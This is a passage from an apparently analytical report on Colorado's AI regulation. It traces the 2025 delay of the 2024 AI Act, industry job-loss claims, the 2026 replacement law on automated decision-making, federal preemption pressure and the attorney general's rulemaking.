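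Rodriguez then replaced his bill with one that only delayed the law's effective date. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that the Senate passed it 32–2. Titone took her name off the bill in protest. The House passed it 48–14 on August 26, and Polis signed it two days later, according to FastDemocracy (2025).

Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, argued that the delay was not a victory for the industry. He cited an Axios count that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, yet none of the Act's duties had changed. Rodriguez had already offered a three-month delay. But Simon underestimated the value of the extra months. The 2026 session opened on January 14, less than three weeks before the Act was originally due to take effect, and the delay gave legislators the whole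 session to change it. Simon also thought the politics had turned against the industry, but the legislature replaced the Act in May 2026.

Morris Saunders welcomed the chance to work on "practical solutions." In a joint September article in Colorado Politics, *From pause to possibility*, the association and the Colorado Chamber also called the delay an opportunity to build on existing progress "rather than starting over." They warned that poorly designed or rushed rules discourage investment.

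### Would Colorado lose jobs by acting alone?

That warning was the industry's main argument throughout the campaign. Barko told senators in May that six other states had stalled similar bills since Polis signed the Act, and that Virginia's governor had vetoed one. She argued that Colorado would be at a severe disadvantage if it alone imposed these costs. According to The Sum & Substance, business leaders said the technology sector contributed $106 billion to the state's economy and provided 10 percent of its jobs.

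The argument is more convincing for some businesses than for others. The Act covered any developer doing business in Colorado, wherever it was based. A company that moved to Texas but kept selling hiring software to Denver employers would still have had to comply, so the Act gave it little reason to move. It might have stopped selling in Colorado instead, which would have hurt its customers there. A startup with mostly local customers would have had more to lose than a national company, because it could not spread the cost of compliance over sales elsewhere.

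The most widely cited estimates come from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise." The report estimated that Colorado could lose up to 30,359 jobs in 2030 through the Act's effects on developers and the technology sector, and about 40,000 through those on businesses that use AI.

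The first figure was based on a study that found weekly venture capital deals in Europe fell by at least 17 percent after the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, took effect. Young and colleagues assumed that growth in Colorado's venture capital would fall by the same proportion, or about $50 million in 2026. Using a model of the state economy, they projected a loss of 328 jobs in 2030. They projected a loss of 764 jobs when they instead used the study's 39.6 percent fall in the amount raised per deal, which they considered more likely.

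To reach 30,359 jobs, they assumed that the Act would also cut the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth by 40 percent. This assumption accounts for almost all of the increase from 764 jobs. The European study does not support it, because it measured investment in new ventures, not the output of established companies, and concerned a general privacy law, not rules for AI in important decisions.

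For businesses that use AI, Young and colleagues assumed that the Act would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They called this "highly conservative" and said they had chosen it partly because there was little data. But 1 percent of production costs is a large sum in industries of this size. They projected that real estate would lose more than 11,000 jobs, although most of a property company's spending has nothing to do with AI. When they instead estimated what the Act would cost employers in human resources, across nearly all industries, they projected a loss of 1,480 jobs.

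The report is also not independent of the association, because it takes its figure for venture capital relative to the size of the economy, and several claims about the technology sector, from an association publication. It mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so it cannot show whether the Act's costs would have exceeded its benefits.

Other opponents repeated the estimates without stating the assumptions behind them. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the 40,000 jobs and said the Chamber had drawn on the same method to estimate that Colorado's rules, applied nationwide, could eliminate 92,000 jobs. The national estimate is little more than twice the one for Colorado alone, which shows how much these models depend on their users' inputs. In June 2026, after the legislature had replaced the Act, the Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer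 lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) still used the 30,000 figure. It also cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that blamed the Act for helping to start a "tech-exodus."

Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber gave some more direct evidence in August 2025, when he said he had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions, considering leaving Colorado or rethinking moves there. This is plausible, since companies dislike legal uncertainty. But he did not name the businesses in that account, and businesses that want a law changed have a reason to threaten to leave.

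### Palantir's move to Miami

Opponents of the Act got a much bigger example in February 2026, when Palantir, a data-analysis company worth more than $300 billion and the largest public company in Colorado, announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. In Complete Colorado's *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move," citing a sentence on the Act in the company's annual report.

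The sentence does not support her. In a long list of legal risks of the kind that public companies disclose to investors, Palantir wrote that Colorado had passed a bill on high-risk AI systems that "mirrors language and several provisions" in the European Union's AI Act. In the same passage, which does not mention the move, Palantir also listed AI laws in California, Utah and Texas and warned that complying with such laws could be "difficult, onerous, and costly."

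The announcement was one line on X and gave no reason, which left local officials guessing (Oreskovic, 2026, *As AI looms over the iPhone’s future, Apple is hedging its bets*). Polis said nobody had told him in advance. J.J. Ament of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce blamed the state's declining competitiveness in general and did not mention AI in the remarks Rutledge quoted.

Palantir may have had other reasons to leave Colorado. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the company had faced local protests over its work for federal immigration authorities, and that two Colorado Democrats in Congress had just promised to give away its donations. It had also moved from California in 2020. The Act may have contributed, but by then legislators had delayed it once and Polis's work group was drafting a replacement.

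It is also unclear how many jobs Colorado lost. Polis believed up to 600 people worked directly or indirectly for Palantir in the state. Rutledge guessed 250 to 400 employees and calculated the income tax on their pay, but a company can change its official address without moving its staff. According to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), Palantir's new headquarters was in a co-working space, at least at first.

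### The critics' replies

The Act's defenders pointed out that it had not taken effect, so no company had yet paid a fine or sent an applicant a notice under it. Any harm until then came from companies' expectations and early spending on compliance. Expectations can affect companies' decisions, but they also depend on what companies hear about a law, and business groups had spent two years calling the Act a threat to the state's economy.

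Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* argued that companies would have had nearly two years to prepare by February 2026. It accused large technology companies and venture capital groups of changing their demands during negotiations while also lobbying Congress to block state AI laws, and said a delay would reward them. It also described the burden on business as modest, given the exemptions for small deployers and the defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The lawyer David Stauss, quoted by PYMNTS, recalled that the main complaint when the bill passed was that it was "incredibly business-friendly."

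The point about two years is weaker than it sounds, because Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised within a month of the signing to revise the Act, and in May 2025 the attorney general still had to write the rules for it. A small company could sensibly have waited to pay for an impact assessment when the legislature might soon abolish the requirement. But the association and its allies had helped create that uncertainty and then used it to argue for more time.

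## The 2026 replacement law and its rules

On October 13, 2025, less than two months after the special session, Polis appointed the Colorado AI Policy Work Group to rewrite the 2024 Act. It had 19 voting members and two non-voting ones, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law*. Unlike the task force, it had a professional facilitator and no legislators or lobbyists. Only five of its members had served on the task force, including Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, who had suggested a facilitator a year earlier.

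The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) described a group of 18 members in three blocs: developers of AI, companies and agencies that use it, and labor and advocacy groups. The first two blocs would have to comply with any law that came out of the talks. The format resembled one the Colorado Chamber had proposed in August. The association had a seat, but it is unclear who filled it.

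If the talks failed, the 2024 Act would take effect on June 30, 2026. In principle, that gave consumer groups a strong position, because businesses had more to fear from that outcome. But legislators had already postponed the Act once, and Furman said she would support another delay if the members could not agree.

### The vote of March 17, 2026

After five months of closed meetings, the work group adopted a draft on March 17, and Polis announced a "unanimous agreement." Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions," meaning they wanted amendments. Morris Saunders said the association was among those that voted yes but wanted changes, though her published statement did not list them. Adam Burrows, a Denver venture capitalist, was one of the few who voted for the draft as it stood.

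The members all agreed to send the draft to the legislature, though they still disagreed about its wording. They had been arguing as late as the night before, and their disputes had included whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. They also had not agreed on how to get the bill passed, and Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado described the next steps as "clear as mud."

Later that month, Morris Saunders and Furman, in *From pause to progress* (2026), presented the result as proof that the 2025 delay had been worthwhile. They wrote that they had asked state leaders to pause and bring in more voices, and "that is exactly what happened." The pause did produce a deal, but the claim about more voices is weaker because the work group was smaller than the task force and its meetings were not fully public.

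The draft replaced most of the 2024 Act's duties with notice requirements. According to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, a business would have 90 days to correct an alleged violation without paying civil penalties, although the attorney general could still ask a court to prevent future violations. The draft also divided liability between developers and deployers according to their fault, which avoided the joint liability that had helped defeat the August 2025 deal.

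### From draft to law

Rodriguez introduced the draft as Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, twelve days before the session ended. Business groups had complained that legislators rushed the 2024 Act through in four weeks. Legislators passed the replacement in eleven days, although the draft had been public since March.

*'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the bill was almost identical to the work group's draft except for the right to cure. Rodriguez called the work group's version a "get-out-of-jail-free card." His bill cut the cure period from 90 days to 60 and ended the right on January 1, 2030. He argued that companies should know by then whether they were giving a disclosure. The Colorado AFL-CIO and several other groups unsuccessfully asked the sponsors to remove the right altogether.

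Morris Saunders and Annette Quintana testified in support of the bill on the association's behalf on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Both had spoken against Rodriguez's earlier revision in May 2025, and Morris Saunders had asked for amendments that August. The association also supported the bill more fully than its closest ally, the Colorado Chamber, for which Furman testified to amend it. The summary does not record what she wanted to change.

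TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* quoted Kim Brown Wilmsen, whom it identified as chair of the association's board, calling the bill "more workable than 205." She also liked its distinction between developers and deployers and its focus on consequential decisions. (The association's own May 2026 list names Adams Price as chair, so the post may have changed hands around then.)

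The House passed the bill 57–6 on May 9, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 34–1 on May 12 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14. In a statement to KUNC, Morris Saunders called the bill "a compromise, shaped by intentional stakeholder engagement," and a more workable approach for startups, small businesses and employers (*Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026).

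### The December 2024 proposals and the 2026 Act

The table compares what the association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber asked for with the text of *Senate Bill 26-189*. The 2026 Act regulates automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar outputs used in decisions about people.

| Subject | December 2024 proposals | 2026 Act | Result |
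|---|---|---|---|
| Covered decisions | For work, only hiring, promotion, termination and pay; for housing, only a primary residence | Access to, selection for and pay in a job; any home purchase or lease in Colorado | Partly met |
| Covered software | Exempt preparatory tasks and internal business tools | Exempts tools that only summarize or organize information, but not scores or rankings that materially influence a decision | Partly met |
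| Meaning of discrimination | A violation of existing law | No separate definition; existing law applies | Met |
| Duty of reasonable care | Limit it to known risks | No such duty | Met and exceeded |
| Impact assessments | Accept more documents prepared for other laws | No assessments | Met and exceeded |
| Self-reporting of discrimination | End it | No such duty | Met |
| Notice before the decision | Keep it | A shorter notice, which can be a public posting | Met |
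| Notice after a rejection | State that AI was a substantial factor, and name the system | Describe the software's role; on request, name it and give the types and sources of data | Partly met |
| Correction of wrong data | Apparently end it | Kept | Refused |
| Human review | Replace the appeal with a report to the attorney general | Kept, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Refused |
| Right to cure | 90 days | 60 days if a cure is possible, with exceptions; ends in 2030 | Partly met |
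| Private right of action | None | No new one | Met |
| Rulemaking | Only rules that implement the law | Rules that "implement and clarify" it, including presumptions about which software it covers | Partly met |
| Start date | February 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Met, but for a month |
| Liability of developers and deployers | No proposal | Divided by relative fault | Not requested |

The association and its partners got more relief from the most expensive duties than they had asked for. Their proposals would have kept a duty of care, risk-management programs and impact assessments in some form, but the 2026 Act requires none of these. The Act has no exemption for small employers, but it also doesn't require the programs and assessments that the 2024 Act had excused them from.

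The two refusals matter to the rejected job applicant in Denver. She can correct wrong personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision. The 2026 Act has stricter rules for that review than the 2024 Act did. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But the employer first has to decide whether a review is commercially reasonable, and a company that rejects thousands of applicants a month could argue that it would be unreasonable to review every rejection. The 2024 Act required human review of an appeal wherever technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the applicant's best interest.

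She also gets less information than the 2024 Act required. The employer must describe the decision and the software's role within 30 days, but the statute no longer explicitly requires it to state the principal reasons for rejecting her. She has to ask for the type and source of the data. The statute also doesn't require anyone to test the software for discrimination, so neither she nor the attorney general will learn of a pattern from such tests.

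The Act exempts software that only performs preparatory tasks, such as summarizing résumés for a recruiter, but the exemption does not extend to a score that materially influences the decision. To meet that standard, the score must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome. An employer might still argue that its recruiter looked at the score and ignored it, which is why the attorney general's power to set presumptions is valuable.

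The rule on relative fault applies when someone sues under existing discrimination law. If a vendor's software undervalues older applicants and the employer makes the problem worse with a badly chosen cutoff, the court divides the fault between them. The vendor is not liable under this rule if the employer used the software in a way the vendor had not intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The Act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This protects a small employer from a large vendor that would otherwise put such a term in its standard contract.

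Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice requirements and the applicant's new rights, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Money or compromise

Rodriguez sponsored the replacement without enthusiasm. He told the Senate committee on May 5 that his 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy.

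Members of the work group described the replacement as a compromise. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, an advocacy group, told the same committee that all sides had made concessions and that amendments might upset the balance. Furman said the result showed what was possible "when you put the right people in the room." Burrows said in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* that liability and enforcement had divided the two sides most and taken hundreds of hours to settle.

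Both accounts can be true, because lobbying can determine what each side expects to happen if talks fail even when the talks are genuine. The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified for the bill, which is hard to explain by industry money alone. But their support does not mean they thought the bill was adequate. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO told a House committee, "This may be the best we can do right now," and warned other states not to treat it as a model.

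Rodriguez's charge is also weak evidence about the association in particular, because he was talking about the industry's spending. Some of the association's larger members could spend far more on their own lobbyists than the association could.

### Pressure from Washington

The second reason Rodriguez gave for accepting a narrower law was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI." Colorado lawmakers had faced the possibility of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, since 2025, when House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Polis's office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state laws "for several years" while Congress wrote a national law.

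Some of the association's allies also supported federal preemption. Ament and Davia (2025), in *AI policy is too important for Colorado to get wrong*, endorsed it on behalf of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and Colorado Concern, a group of business leaders. TECNA, the Technology Councils of North America, which represents about 60 regional technology trade groups, also endorsed it but did not name those groups in its statement. The Colorado Technology Association did not sign the Ament and Davia article, and its own position on federal preemption is not on record.

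Congress did not adopt the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Colorado General Assembly staff noted that it singled out the state's "law banning 'algorithmic discrimination.'" Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Trump was threatening to withhold money from the state. Weiser threatened to sue. Experts who briefed state legislators in January 2026 thought the order created administrative obstacles for states but would probably end up in court.

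A more direct threat came in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 Act. The U.S. Justice Department joined the challenge, and Weiser agreed that month to suspend enforcement.

The suit came after the work group's vote, so it cannot explain the draft. The executive order and the prospect of federal legislation may have influenced the members, but Polis had wanted a narrower law since 2024. The suit mattered more in May because it changed what would happen if legislators rejected the draft. The 2024 Act would still have taken effect in June, but only the attorney general could enforce it, so nobody would have enforced it while the suspension lasted. That gave consumer groups much less reason to hold out for the Act.

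*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the latest report on the suit, described it on October 8 as continuing. It also described enforcement of the 2026 Act as suspended, which appears to confuse the two laws. Weiser made his agreement in April, before the 2026 Act existed, and the new duties do not begin until January 1, 2027.

Congress could also still preempt the law. StateScoop reported that a coalition of state lawmakers opposed a more recent proposal in Congress because it would override state laws on developing AI models without replacing them with a federal framework. Colorado's law mostly concerns how businesses use software, so a rule like that might not affect the notices to applicants. It would be more likely to override the requirement that developers give employers documentation.

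### Writing the rules

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what businesses must tell people after an adverse decision and on correction and human review. He can also clarify when software materially influences a decision. TSS Colorado reported in May that several technology and business groups planned to raise their remaining concerns during the rulemaking.

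Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the draft proposed detailed standards for material influence, notices and meaningful human review, and extended obligations to midstream developers, the companies between the original developer and the final user. On the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office promised a revised draft by September 23. It released that draft on October 6, 20 days before the October 26 public hearing and less than three months before the law's start date.

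Business groups again asked for more time. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revised draft was an improvement. He wanted obligations under the rules to begin at least twelve months after the final version or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. He also asked for a narrower presumption about material influence and a published estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar complaints at the hearing from technology, banking and other industries, along with concerns about conflicts with existing laws.

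Weiser had offered only a statement that his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that this would not bind future enforcement decisions, a reasonable worry because Weiser's term ends in January. But Weiser probably could not grant the full delay, because the legislature wrote January 1, 2027 into the statute. The Act does not make that date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although the law firm Davis Polk described it that way. If the rules are late, an employer will owe applicants notices and reviews without detailed instructions on how to provide them.

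The right to cure already reduces this risk. An employer whose first notice leaves something out by mistake will usually have 60 days to correct it. But the attorney general does not have to offer a cure for "repeated" violations, and an employer could send the same faulty notice to 500 applicants before anyone pointed out the problem. Crenshaw asked for a rule defining "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones, not isolated errors. Some clarification would help small employers without delaying anyone's rights, though a faulty notice sent 500 times could itself count as systemic.

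Three consumer groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, submitted comments asking for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing. It is unclear whether the Colorado Technology Association submitted comments or testified. There was no sign of final rules by early December 2026.
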